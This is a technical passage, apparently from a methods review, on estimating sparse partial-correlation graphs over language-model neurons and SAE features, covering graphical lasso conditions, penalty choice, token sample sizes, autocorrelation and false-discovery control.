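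The graphical lasso needs a similar condition on pairs of units. Let Γ = Σ ⊗ Σ, a matrix with a row and a column for every pair. For Gaussian data, Ravikumar and colleagues describe it as the covariance between products of units, such as x_1x_2 and x_3x_4. If E contains the true edges and the diagonal entries, and E^c contains the pairs without an edge, the condition is

‖Γ_{E^cE} (Γ_EE)⁻¹‖_∞ ≤ 1 − α,

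where ‖·‖_∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

They compare the two conditions on a diamond-shaped graph of four units, an example from Meinshausen. Every pair of units is connected except 1 and 4. The correlation is 0 between units 2 and 3, 2ρ² between units 1 and 4, and ρ for every other pair.

For neighbourhood selection, predicting unit 4 from units 2 and 3 gives two coefficients of ρ, so the condition is 2ρ < 1, which holds for correlations below 0.5. For the graphical lasso, the condition is 4ρ(ρ + 1) < 1, which holds only below about 0.207. Although this condition is sufficient rather than necessary, Ravikumar and colleagues cite Meinshausen's result that the graphical lasso misses the true graph at any sample size once ρ exceeds about 0.23.

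The failure is sometimes too large to correct afterwards. The following values come from applying the graphical lasso to the exact correlations with ρ = 0.4 and λ = 0.1.

| Pair | True partial correlation | Graphical lasso estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The four sides | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.32 | −0.06 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 0.07 |

The false edge is stronger than the true edge between 2 and 3, so any threshold that removes the false edge also removes the true one. Raising the penalty λ does not help either, because the false edge disappears only when λ reaches about 0.30, and by then the edge between 2 and 3 has gone too.

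The contrast is similar for a star of four units, in which one hub is connected to the three others. The graphical lasso's condition holds up to a correlation of 0.414, while the condition for neighbourhood selection holds for any correlation below 1. Ravikumar and colleagues say they do not know whether the graphical lasso's condition is always stricter.

The condition is especially strict when units share several neighbours. Arenaza, Samengo and Risau-Gusman (2026), in *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models*, checked a graph in which two units connect to the same 14 others. The graphical lasso's condition held only for partial correlations up to about 0.036, which is 19% of the largest value the graph allows. Two inputs that feed the same group of neurons would produce much the same pattern.

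### Near-duplicate and split features

Language model activations probably violate irrepresentability often, because many units nearly duplicate or combine others. Suppose a unit B equals A₁ + A₂ plus noise, where A₁ and A₂ are uncorrelated SAE features, and the SAE also contains a broader feature P that is almost exactly the sum of A₁ and A₂. With all three features standardised, regressing P on A₁ and A₂ gives two coefficients of 0.71. Their sum is 1.41, which exceeds the limit of 1, so the condition fails.

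Predicting B from A₁ and A₂ incurs a lasso penalty of 2λ, while predicting it from P incurs a penalty of 1.41λ and fits almost as well. The lasso therefore tends to add an edge between B and P, even though B does not depend on P, and to omit the edges from B to A₁ and A₂.

This is an inference from the tendency of SAEs to spread one concept over many overlapping features, which Bhalla and colleagues observed in Llama. None of the studies discussed so far measured irrepresentability on a language model's activations, and we don't know how often or by how much the condition fails.

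Two nearly identical features could mislead anyone who looks for hub neurons in a precision matrix, as two genes did in a study of prostate cancer patients. The genes, SEMG1 and SEMG2, had a correlation of 0.999. The study scored each gene as a hub by adding up the squared entries in its row of the precision matrix, and SEMG1 ranked third with a score of 3,777,822. When Bogdan, Chojecki and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data without SEMG2 in *Identifying Network Hubs with the Partial Correlation Graphical LASSO*, SEMG1's score fell to 1,010 and its rank to 21st. A score based on partial correlations, which cannot exceed 1, picked out a different gene.

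### Choosing the penalty

The penalty λ largely determines how many edges the graph has. On standardised data, the graphical lasso gives an empty graph once λ reaches the largest sample correlation, and it keeps almost every edge as λ approaches zero.

Cross-validation fits the model on part of the data with each λ and chooses the λ whose fit best predicts the rest. It tends to keep too many edges because a false edge with a tiny weight hardly affects the predictions, whereas a larger λ shrinks every true edge and makes the predictions noticeably worse. Cross-validation is also slow, since trying 20 values of λ on 10 splits takes 200 fits.

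The extended BIC minimises

−n [log det Θ̂ − tr(SΘ̂)] + k log n + 4γ k log p,

where k is the number of edges and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how strict the rule is. Each edge has to improve the fit by enough to cover a fixed charge. For 768 units, 1,000 independent tokens and γ = 0.5, an edge covers its charge only if its partial correlation is above roughly 0.14, ignoring shrinkage. With 100,000 tokens the figure is about 0.016. The rule usually keeps fewer edges than cross-validation, but with enough data it will accept very weak ones. Eftekhari, Vega and colleagues (2026), in *The Regularization Parameter*, warn that the extended BIC is derived for large samples, so it can mislead when a study has many units and comparatively few tokens.

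Stability-based rules refit the graph on subsamples of the data and favour a penalty at which the edges change little across subsamples. They tend to give sparser graphs than cross-validation.

The rule used to set the penalty can greatly change the estimated graph. Arenaza and colleagues simulated random graphs of 256 units, each with about 17.5 neighbours, and ran neighbourhood selection with two such rules. With the extended BIC, it reported many edges, of which 82% were true with 256 samples (n = p) but only 17% with 32. With a penalty designed to limit false connections, the same method reported almost no edges on the same data. A reader who saw only one of the two graphs could not tell how much of it came from the rule.

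Two estimators can choose different edges even when they choose the same number. Kovács and colleagues estimated networks of 39 plant genes with 100 edges each, once with the graphical lasso and once with a penalty that was half lasso and half ridge. The two networks shared 97 edges. The overlap was 89 edges after the researchers removed the first principal component, a common way to correct for hidden influences, and 83 when each estimator instead shrank the precision matrix towards a diagonal target matrix.

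Bogdan and colleagues found larger differences when they compared four estimators on 124 gene measurements from 210 people, keeping 2% of the possible entries for each. One graph had four clear hubs, another had one hub, which was not among those four, and the other two had no clear structure. In two of the graphs, CCT8, the gene they wanted to explain, had only one neighbour in common. The true network was unknown, so these examples show how sensitive the graphs are to the estimator, but not which graph is right.

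### Shrinkage, scale and missing edges

The lasso penalty makes every estimated edge too weak. For two standardised units with a correlation of 0.5, a penalty of 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.3, however many tokens the researcher collects. In the diamond, the true partial correlation of −0.32 shrank to −0.06. Estimates from a penalised fit can rank edges, with some risk of error, but do not measure their strength. A common remedy is to refit the chosen graph without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage but keeps any mistakes in the choice of edges.

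The penalty also depends on scale. Multiplying a unit's activations by 10 divides its off-diagonal entries in Θ by 10, which lowers the penalty on its edges but leaves its partial correlations unchanged. Without standardisation, a hidden-state coordinate with massive activations would therefore gain edges more easily.

Standardising the units removes this problem but creates another. Since

|Θ_ij| = |partial correlation| × √(Θ_ii Θ_jj),

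the same partial correlation costs more when Θ_ii is large. For a standardised unit, Θ_ii is large when the other units predict it well. If they explain 98% of its variance, Θ_ii is 50, and an edge to a unit with Θ_jj = 1 costs about seven times as much as an edge of the same strength between two such units. In a language model, this would penalise redundant features and hubs most. Nguyen and Basu (2026), in *LARGE*, cite simulations by Carter and colleagues in which standardisation made the true graph impossible to recover at any λ.

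Shrinkage and scale are both reasons not to read a zero as evidence that an edge is absent. A zero means only that the rest of the fitted graph reproduces the pair's covariance to within λ. In simulations by Arenaza and colleagues, the true partial correlations were all about 0.105 in size. With 512 to 1,024 samples, the graphical lasso tuned by extended BIC estimated nearly every true edge as exactly zero. With 2,048 samples, it found almost all of the true edges, but also more false ones. Researchers who want to claim that two units are unrelated need an upper limit on the strength of any edge between them, which a penalised estimate does not provide.

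### Is sparsity a fair assumption?

Sparse estimators work best when each unit depends directly on only a few others. This condition can fail even when few SAE features are active on each token. For example, a strict TopK rule makes every pair of features conditionally dependent.

There are other reasons for doubt when units share a residual stream. In the earlier example, p units shared one unrecorded driver, and each pair had a correlation of 0.5 and a partial correlation of 1/p. Suppose we apply the graphical lasso to these exact correlations. Any λ below 0.5 lowers all the fitted correlations equally and keeps every edge, while any λ of 0.5 or more gives an empty graph. No penalty keeps only some of the edges, because no sparse graph describes the data. In a real sample, the correlations would differ slightly by chance, and those differences would partly determine which edges survived.

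This example also weakens Yin and colleagues' argument that a sparsity penalty removes the weak dependencies that missing units cause. The penalty acts on the unexplained covariance, so a very weak edge can survive if it helps explain a strong correlation. A separate threshold on the fitted partial correlations would remove these edges.

Sparsity is more plausible when a study also models the shared influence. The sparse-plus-low-rank method of Chandrasekaran and colleagues does this, but irrepresentability is still a problem. *Robust Latent Variable Graphical Models* (2026) gives a version of the irrepresentability condition for graphs with hidden variables, which reduces to the graphical lasso's condition when there are none.

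A study could instead regress each unit on the units in earlier layers that can feed into it. But a neuron's input weights are rarely zero, so the true set of inputs is dense. A sparse graph could still be a good summary if a few inputs account for most of the variation in the neuron's activation on the chosen text. A researcher would have to check this, for example by measuring how much of that variation the selected inputs explain on new text.

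### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

The partial correlation graphical lasso, which Carter and colleagues introduced in 2024, penalises partial correlations instead of the entries of Θ, so rescaling a unit no longer changes the graph. Bogdan and colleagues show that its irrepresentability condition is also weaker than the graphical lasso's. In the chain with correlations of 0.6, the quantity that must stay below 1 is 1.2 for the graphical lasso and 0.76 for the new method. The new condition always holds for a single hub connected to any number of other units. In other cases it can fail, and then the chance of recovering the correct graph is at most one half, even with unlimited data.

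However, the problem is no longer convex and can have several solutions. For example, when two units have a correlation of about 0.91 and λ = 1, a graph with no edge and a graph with a partial correlation of about 0.85 tie for the best score.

Nguyen and Basu modify the graphical lasso to give each unit its own penalty. They point out that the standard algorithm in effect runs p linked regressions with the same penalty λ, even though some units are much noisier than others. Their method, LARGE, estimates the noise in each regression and sets the penalty accordingly, and the user chooses a significance level instead of λ. In simulations, LARGE did about as well as existing methods when n was larger than p, and consistently better when n equaled p.

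Eftekhari and colleagues replace the search for λ with a formula that sets a separate penalty for each pair, so that an edge would meet its optimality condition with a chosen probability if the data were resampled. They report that the formula gives estimates about as accurate as those from cross-validation, recovers the true edges better, and runs several orders of magnitude faster. The formula uses a variance that is exact only for Gaussian data, though they also tested it on non-Gaussian data.

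Arenaza and colleagues' estimator addresses all three problems. It treats each partial correlation as coming either from a narrow "spike" around zero or from a flat "slab" covering every value from −1 to 1. Large partial correlations almost certainly belong to the slab, so the method hardly shrinks them. It is also unaffected by scale, and its one setting depends only on n and p.

They tested it against six other estimators in 240 simulated conditions, all with 256 units. Wherever it found more than 1% of the true edges, over 97% of the edges it reported were true, and no competing method did better on both measures. But in 157 of the conditions it found less than 1% of the true edges. Its reported edges are therefore usually right, but an empty graph is only weak evidence that there are no edges. The partial correlation graphical lasso did much worse in these tests. In the densest random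 graphs, both it and the ordinary graphical lasso found almost no true edges at 512 to 1,024 samples.

These gains may not carry over to activations. Arenaza and colleagues used Gaussian data in which all the true partial correlations had the same size, and their graphs had a third as many nodes as a graph of the 768 hidden-state coordinates of a GPT-2 layer.

### Computing cost

Most of these methods start from the full covariance matrix, whose size grows with p². For an SAE with 24,576 features, the matrix takes about 4.8 gigabytes in double precision. *Compressive Recovery of Sparse Precision Matrices* (Vayer, Lasalle and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing it with a much smaller random summary of the data. In theory, the summary needs a number of entries proportional to (p + 2k) log p for a graph with at most k edges, so it saves memory only if the graph is sparse.

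Computing time grows faster than memory. *Local and Mixing-Based Algorithms for Gaussian Graphical Model Selection from Glauber Dynamics* (2024) timed the graphical lasso on graphs of 40 to 640 units and found that the time grew roughly as p³. If that continued, a graph of 24,576 features would take about 57,000 times as long as one of 640. According to Mateos and colleagues, better algorithms can handle thousands of nodes in a few minutes when the graph is sparse. A weak penalty produces more edges, and denser graphs take longer to estimate. Neighbourhood selection can save time by running its p regressions in parallel.

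Researchers have handled many more variables by limiting the task. *Large Scale Partial Correlation Screening with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) screened 100,000 variables for strong partial correlations in about two hours, though with only 30 samples and simulated variables that were all independent. *Fast nonparametric estimation of sparse precision matrices with a priori sparsity structure* (2026) aims to estimate matrices for a million variables or more in minutes, but the user has to specify in advance which entries can be non-zero, which is what researchers studying a neuron network are trying to find. The order of a transformer's layers can rule out direct interactions within a layer, but it leaves almost every pair of units in different layers as a possible edge.

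## How many tokens are needed?

Memory and computing time limit how many units a graph can include. With fewer tokens, a study can detect only stronger edges. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar activations, so a long text contains less information than its token count suggests.

### Inverting a sample covariance matrix

An estimate without a penalty needs more tokens than neurons. The sample covariance matrix is an average of n rank-one matrices, one per token. Subtracting the mean activation removes one dimension, so the matrix has rank at most n − 1. For 768 neurons and a text of 512 tokens, the rank is at most 511, so at least 257 eigenvalues are zero and the matrix has no inverse.

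Having somewhat more tokens than units is still not enough. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along one direction. If 768 units are unrelated and each has variance 1, every true eigenvalue is 1. With 1,536 independent tokens, p/n is 0.5, and a standard result of random matrix theory, the Marchenko–Pastur law, puts the sample eigenvalues between

(1 − √0.5)² = 0.09 and (1 + √0.5)² = 2.9.

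By chance, the units seem to vary very little along some directions and nearly three times as much as they really do along others. Ravikumar and colleagues note that neither the eigenvalues nor the eigenvectors converge to their true values if p grows in proportion to n.

Inversion makes this worse because it replaces each eigenvalue with its reciprocal, so the directions whose variance the sample most underestimates get the most weight. The eigenvalues of the estimated precision matrix range from 0.34 to 11.7 and average about 2 instead of 1. The diagonal entries are also about 2, which would mean that the other units explain half of each unit's variance, when they actually explain none of it.

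Partial correlations are less distorted, because the factor of 2 cancels when we divide by the diagonal entries. Their typical error is about 1/√(n − p), or 0.036 here, compared with 0.026 for plain correlations. Holding 766 other units fixed reduces the effective number of tokens by 766, so with 800 tokens the typical error would be 0.17. A study of 768 units would need roughly 320,000 independent tokens to keep all the eigenvalues within about 10% of 1.

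### Rates for sparse graphs

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, explains that structure such as sparsity can make inference possible even when there are more variables than observations. If each unit has only a few neighbours, an estimator doesn't have to learn all p(p − 1)/2 entries equally well.

For the graphical lasso, Ravikumar and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true precision matrix, and contains no false edges, with high probability if

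n > C d² (1 + 8/α)² (τ log p + log 4).

Here d is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row of Θ, which is one more than the largest number of neighbours any neuron has. The margin in the irrepresentability condition is α, and τ, which must exceed 2, sets how likely the result is to hold. The constant C depends on the covariance matrix. To find every true edge, n must also grow as log p / θ², where θ is the smallest absolute value among the non-zero off-diagonal entries of Θ.

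With C and α fixed, the number of tokens needed is proportional to (d² + 1/θ²) log p for the graphical lasso and (d + 1/θ²) log p for neighbourhood selection. Ravikumar and colleagues suspect that the square on d is an artefact of their proof, so the methods' actual requirements may differ less than these rates do.

The requirement scales with log p, so going from 768 neurons to 24,576 SAE features, which raises log p from 6.6 to 10.1, increases it by only 52% if d and the other constants stay the same. But d may well increase, because each unit could have more neighbours in an SAE with 32 times as many units. Doubling d could double or quadruple the first term, and halving the strength of the weakest edge quadruples the second.

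The constants are too large for the formula to guide the choice of sample size. Even in the easiest case, where 768 Gaussian units are unrelated and have variance 1, C is 115,200. With τ = 3, the guarantee requires about 199 million independent tokens to recover a graph with no edges. If one unit had ten neighbours, it would require at least 24 billion.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. In Arenaza and colleagues' simulations, the graphical lasso found almost all the true edges with only 2,048 samples. The rates also assume irrepresentability, and they are more useful for comparing designs than for choosing n.

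The formula also assumes that the activations have light tails. Its log p term applies when extreme values are about as rare as in a Gaussian distribution. If the researcher can assume only that the eighth moments are finite, Ravikumar and colleagues replace log p with a power of p slightly above 1. For 768 units, that factor is more than 768 instead of 6.6.

The logarithmic rate still applies to binary features because they are bounded, but with a much larger constant. For features that fire on one token in 1,000, the guarantee requires roughly 3,400 times as many tokens as for Gaussian units.

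Non-Gaussian data can also make the graphical lasso less accurate. In *Zero-Flow Encoders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 2,048 samples of 64 variables, or 32 samples per variable. The probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranked above a randomly chosen missing one was 0.94 for Gaussian data. It fell to 0.88 when they truncated the variables and to 0.78 when they applied another nonlinear transformation, although neither change altered the true graph.

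### The weakest edge

Some number of tokens is too small for any method. Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran (2010), in *Information-theoretic bounds on model selection for Gaussian Markov random fields*, derived a lower bound on the sample size needed to recover every edge of a graph. Misra, Vuffray and Lokhov (2017), in *Information Theoretic Optimal Learning of Gaussian Graphical Models*, write it as the larger of two terms. The simpler one is

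n > [log((p − d)(p − d − 1)/2) − 1] / (4κ²),

where d is now the largest number of neighbours and κ is the weakest edge's partial correlation, ignoring its sign. According to *Learning Some Popular Gaussian Graphical Models without Condition Number Bounds* (2019), a bound of this form reflects the difficulty of telling an empty graph from a graph with one weak edge in an unknown place. More possible places make the task slightly harder, and a weaker edge makes it much harder.

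With 768 units, at most ten neighbours each, and a weakest partial correlation of 0.05, the full bound is about 1,290 independent tokens. If the weakest partial correlation is 0.01, the bound rises to about 28,900. Neither figure depends on irrepresentability or on the choice of estimator.

Misra and colleagues also give a method, DICE, whose guarantee depends only on p, d, κ and the accepted chance of error. For each unit, it searches candidate sets of d neighbours and rejects a set if adding other units reveals a missing neighbour. In the same example, with κ = 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, the guarantee requires about 5.3 million tokens, roughly 4,000 times the lower bound. Misra and colleagues describe this gap as a constant factor, while Tirukkonda and Dasarathy (2026), in *Mixing-Free and Signal-Optimal Learning of Gaussian Graphical Models from Glauber Dynamics*, describe it as a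 factor of d.

DICE is impractical for a graph like this because its running time grows as p^(2d+1), which is about 10⁶⁰ for 768 units with ten neighbours each. It is useful for showing that the extra conditions the lasso methods require aren't inherent to the problem.

Near-redundant units can increase the number of tokens some methods need without changing the lower bound. Misra and colleagues consider a unit with equally strong edges to two others, whose partial correlation with each other is close to −1. Suppose each edge has strength 0.1 and the partial correlation is −0.99. If an analysis leaves out one of those two units, the first unit's correlation with the other is only 0.007. A method that tests pairs against small sets of other units would then need about 200 times as many tokens to detect the edge.

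### A worked power calculation

A power calculation gives a more realistic figure for planning a study. It finds the number of tokens, n, needed to detect an edge of a given strength with a chosen probability. An example is a network of 768 neurons and an edge with a partial correlation of 0.05, assuming Gaussian data, independent tokens and no penalty.

1. There are 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 pairs. To keep the chance of any false edge at 5%, the Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of pairs, which gives a threshold of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ for each p-value. In a two-sided test, an estimate must be 5.23 standard errors from zero to pass.
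2. For the test to detect the edge 80% of the time, its expected value must lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 6.07 in all.
3. Fisher's transformation, z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), makes the estimate of a partial correlation r approximately normal. With the other 766 units held fixed, its standard error is 1/√(n − 769). For r = 0.05, z is 0.05004.
4. Setting 0.05004 × √(n − 769) equal to 6.07 gives n = 769 + (6.07 / 0.05004)², which is about 15,500.

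For a partial correlation of 0.01, the same steps give 769 + (6.07 / 0.01)², or about 370,000 tokens. The next table adds an SAE with 24,576 features, treated as if they were Gaussian.

| Partial correlation | Tokens for 768 neurons | Tokens for 24,576 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,400 | 29,800 |
| 0.05 | 15,500 | 45,500 |
| 0.01 | 370,000 | 550,000 |

In the larger graph, most of the tokens required for a strong edge are needed to hold the other features fixed. The number of tokens required for a weak edge depends more on the edge's strength than on the size of the graph.

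At 80% power, the test misses on average one in five edges of exactly the chosen strength. A less strict correction for the number of tests would reduce the number of tokens needed, n, but would not change how n depends on the strength of the edge.

With 768 neurons and a single text of 1,024 independent tokens, the test reliably detects partial correlations only above about 0.36, compared with 0.19 for plain correlations. This is a practical reason to use plain correlations on short texts, even though they don't control for the other neurons.

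### Tokens are not independent

All these figures are for independent tokens. Activations at neighbouring positions are usually similar, because the topic, language and style of a text persist. A second token from the same sentence therefore adds less information than a token from a different document.

In 1935 the statistician M. S. Bartlett derived a correction for the correlation between two series that are unrelated to each other. Let r_A(k) be the autocorrelation of unit A at lag k, which is its correlation with itself k tokens earlier. The effective sample size is approximately

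n / (1 + 2 Σ r_A(k) r_B(k)),

where the sum runs over all lags k from 1 upwards. If both units have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.8 that decays geometrically, each product is 0.64^k and the sum is 0.64 / 0.36 = 1.78. The denominator is 4.56, so 1,024 tokens count as about 225.

The effective number of tokens depends only on the product of the two autocorrelations, so it isn't reduced if A persists but B varies independently from token to token. If both have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.95, 1,024 tokens count as about 52, and the typical error of their correlation is 0.14 instead of 0.03. A study that tests every pair as if it had 1,024 independent tokens would therefore find most of its false edges between slowly varying units. Those edges might look meaningful because slowly varying units tend to represent topics and other broad properties of a text.

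For partial correlations, what matters is the autocorrelation of the residuals from regressing each unit on the others. This may be lower than the autocorrelation of the activations themselves, because the other units can account for much of the activity that persists from token to token. If it were still 0.8, the token requirements in the power calculation would rise from 15,500 to about 71,000 and from 370,000 to 1.7 million.

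### How long activations persist

Recent measurements confirm that this dependence is substantial. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) studied five language models, from Pythia-160M to Gemma 2 9B, on two collections of English text. They measured how similar a layer's activation vectors are at two positions a given distance apart, and how many consecutive tokens each SAE feature stays active for. Total autocorrelation and typical feature persistence both increased with depth, although persistence levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the network. A token sample large enough for an early layer may therefore be too small for a late one.

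To check that persistent features contribute to the autocorrelation, they removed one such feature's direction from the activations while it was active. The autocorrelation fell by 3% to 13%, depending on the model and text. Removing a feature that was active but not persistent changed it by less than 1%.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how strongly later activations in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B still pointed in a feature's direction after that feature fired. The signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in a control made by joining sentences from different documents, so part of the persistence comes from the document as a whole. Persistence also varied widely across features, so no single effective sample size applies to every pair in a graph.

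Bartlett's formula assumes that the autocorrelation depends only on the distance between tokens, but *Priors in Time* found that it also changes with position in the text. In the same experiments, the 500 preceding activations could explain up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Some of this fit is automatic, because a combination of 500 vectors can fit part of any activation, but the result still suggests that a token late in a text adds less new information than an early one.

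### Clustering by document

Cagnetta and Acevedo found that autocorrelation levels off above zero at long distances, because each text has its own average activation. This plateau is higher in deeper layers, and it remained when they shuffled the tokens within each text.

The plateau matters most when a study pools many documents. Suppose any two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.1 for unit A and 0.1 for unit B, and that A and B are unrelated. With m tokens per document, the effective sample size is

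n / (1 + (m − 1) × 0.1 × 0.1).

For 1,000 documents of 1,024 tokens each, the denominator is 11.2, so the roughly one million tokens are equivalent to about 91,000 independent ones. Making the documents longer hardly helps, because each document contributes the equivalent of at most 100 independent tokens, which limits 1,000 documents to 100,000.

Suppose neuron A responds to sport and neuron B to legal language. A sample of 20 documents might happen to include three about lawsuits in sport. The correlation between A and B would then come from just those three documents, even if they contained thousands of tokens.

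A graph of a single text avoids this particular error, but its estimand is the correlation within that text, not over a corpus.

One remedy is thinning, which means keeping only, say, every tenth token. With a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.8, tokens ten apart have a correlation of only 0.11, so the usual formulas nearly apply. But thinning leaves about 102 of the 1,024 tokens, while the full text was equivalent to 225 independent tokens, and it does not remove the plateau. Taking a few tokens from each of many documents addresses both problems, though the model still has to process the text before each sampled token.

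Statisticians can sometimes use dependent data without thinning it. Tirukkonda and Dasarathy study a process that updates one randomly chosen variable at a time, drawing its new value from its distribution given its neighbours. They recover the graph from a single run, without waiting for the effect of the starting point to fade. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their first method needs p d² / κ² updates, or about 31 million for p = 768 units with d = 10 neighbours and a weakest edge of κ = 0.05. The proof depends on knowing exactly how each update happens. A transformer does not produce its activations this way, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

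### Rare features

Sparse features need far more tokens than dense neurons, because most tokens provide little information about them. In an SAE with 24,576 features and 32 active on each token, the average feature fires on one token in 768. Two independent features that each fire on one token in 1,000 will fire together on one token in a million, so ten million tokens would contain about ten examples.

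A count of ten joint firings is very noisy. Even with independent tokens, chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 17. For a pair whose true pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero, the estimate would then range from −1.3 to 0.8 bits.

The score becomes less stable as the expected count falls. In one million tokens, the expected number of joint firings is one. The score is zero if the features fire together once and 1 bit if they do so twice. They have a 37% chance of never firing together, in which case the score is minus infinity, the logarithm of zero. Some studies avoid infinite scores by adding a small constant to every count, but the constant then largely determines the score of a rare pair.

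If two features fire independently, each on one token in 10,000, we would expect them to fire together 0.1 times in ten million tokens. A single co-occurrence is ten times that expected count, which gives a PMI of 3.3 bits. About 10% of such pairs would fire together at least once by chance. If all 24,576 features were this rare and independent, about 29 million pairs would score at least 3.3 bits.

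An absence of joint firings is also weak evidence. If the expected count is ten, the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. That would be convincing for a pair the researcher chose in advance, but among 302 million independent pairs it would happen about 14,000 times.

The data contain even less information if features stay active for several tokens at a time, because ten joint firings may then come from only two sentences. Counting separate episodes of joint firing instead of tokens would measure the evidence more accurately.

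Other scores are more stable but less sensitive. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) lists several, including the phi coefficient and the Dice score. Phi is the Pearson correlation of two on/off variables, and Dice is twice the joint count divided by the sum of the two features' separate counts. Suppose the two features that each fire on one token in 1,000 fire together ten times as often as chance predicts, or 100 times in ten million tokens. Phi is then 0.009 and the Dice score is 0.01. One extra coincidence hardly changes either score, but both would fall below almost any threshold even though the association is strong.

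### Why more general text may not help

Collecting more tokens improves detection only slowly when features fire rarely. Suppose two features each fire on about 0.1% of tokens, and fire together twice as often as chance predicts. A study would need about 70 million independent tokens to detect this with 80% power and a Bonferroni correction for 302 million pairs, and neither feature would fire on 99.8% of those tokens.

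More general text can also give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Suppose both features fire only in chemistry texts, which make up 1% of the corpus. Within chemistry, each fires on 10% of tokens, independently of the other. Over the whole corpus, each fires on one token in 1,000, and they fire together on one in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate expected by chance, so the PMI is 6.6 bits. Ten million tokens would contain about 1,000 joint firings, enough to estimate that value accurately. More tokens would only make the estimate more precise, although the features are independent within chemistry.

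A sample of 100,000 tokens of chemistry would contain just as many joint firings, and the PMI between the features would be close to zero. Targeted text therefore requires fewer tokens and is more informative about whether the features are related within the subject. But the result holds only for that subject, and the researcher must know in advance which texts activate the features. Selecting texts because a feature fires in them can also distort the graph, as conditioning on a common effect does.

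### Token counts in published studies

Published sample sizes range from hundreds of tokens to tens of millions. The graph-probing study by Zheng and colleagues used the fewest, with 256 to 1,024 tokens per graph. If both units in a pair had a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.8, only plain correlations above about 0.39 could be detected reliably, even with 1,024 tokens. To find hubs, Zheng and colleagues averaged graphs over thousands of texts, which removes most of this noise.

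Li and colleagues had a much easier task, with about 100,000 tokens for only 144 attention heads. If the tokens were independent, that would be enough to detect correlations as small as about 0.02 after a Bonferroni correction. A lag-one autocorrelation of 0.8 would raise that threshold to about 0.04, and clustering by document could raise it further. Even so, sampling error is probably not the main weakness of their graph.

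When a study combines tokens into larger units, its sample size is the number of those units. Yin and colleagues averaged each SAE feature over a sentence, so their sample size is 8,551 sentences, however many tokens those contain. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* counts a feature as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there passes a threshold, then extends these labels to paragraphs, subchapters and chapters. Each level has fewer units to count than the one before. In a book of 50 chapters, two independent features that each appear in half the chapters would usually share between 9 and 16 chapters by chance.

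*MetaSAEs* (2026) has the largest sample among these studies, computing how often features fire over 35 million tokens. It first uses 5 million tokens to set a fixed activation threshold for each feature. A feature that fires on one token in 1,000 would be active about 5,000 times in that sample, but one that fires on one in a million would be active only about five times, so its threshold would be very uncertain. Even in 35 million independent tokens, two unrelated features that each fire on one token in 1,000 would fire together only about 35 times, with a typical error of six.

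## How can false edges be controlled across millions of pairs?

Even with plenty of tokens, a study that tests every pair of units will report some edges by chance. An SAE with 131,072 features has about 8.6 billion pairs. If none of the features were related and a researcher drew an edge wherever the p-value fell below 0.05, the graph would have about 430 million false edges.

### Corrections for many tests

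The Bonferroni correction from the power calculation divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a p-value threshold of 5.8 × 10⁻¹² here. An estimate must be 6.9 standard errors from zero to pass, compared with 5.2 for 768 neurons. Most uses of a graph don't need such strict protection against a single false edge, since a few false edges among thousands would do little harm.

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed instead limiting the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported edges that are false. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most (k/m)q, where q is the target rate. It accepts the pairs with the k smallest p-values as edges. The next table shows the results for five pairs with q = 0.05, alongside those of a stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli.

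| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0044 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0088 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0131 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0175 |
| 5 | 0.620 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0219 |

Bonferroni accepts only the first pair, while Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the first three. The second p-value is above its limit, but it passes because the third is below its limit. A threshold of 0.027 would let through at most 5 × 0.027 = 0.135 false edges on average, which is 4.5% of the three accepted. Benjamini–Hochberg uses the highest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below q. The guarantee covers the whole list of edges, not a subset picked out later.

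Tests that share a unit are often dependent. Suppose A is unrelated to B and C, while B and C have a correlation of 0.9. Across repeated samples, the estimated correlation of A with B and that of A with C will have a correlation of about 0.9. So if A seems related to B by chance, it will usually seem related to C as well. If an SAE has 50 near-copies of one feature, a single chance correlation between that feature and an unrelated unit can produce 50 false edges.

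The Bonferroni correction remains valid under any dependence, because the chance of at least one false edge can't exceed the sum of the chances for each pair. Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof for their procedure assumed independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) showed that the procedure also works under a form of positive dependence, in which a larger value of one test statistic makes larger values of the others more likely. This condition is hard to establish for a graph. Edges can be positive or negative, so studies need two-sided tests, for which the proof requires stronger assumptions.

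Benjamini and Yekutieli's own version works under any dependence between the tests. It divides the target rate q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. With five tests the divisor is 2.28, and only the first pair in the table passes. With 8.6 billion tests it is about 23.5, so a target of 10% becomes 0.43%.

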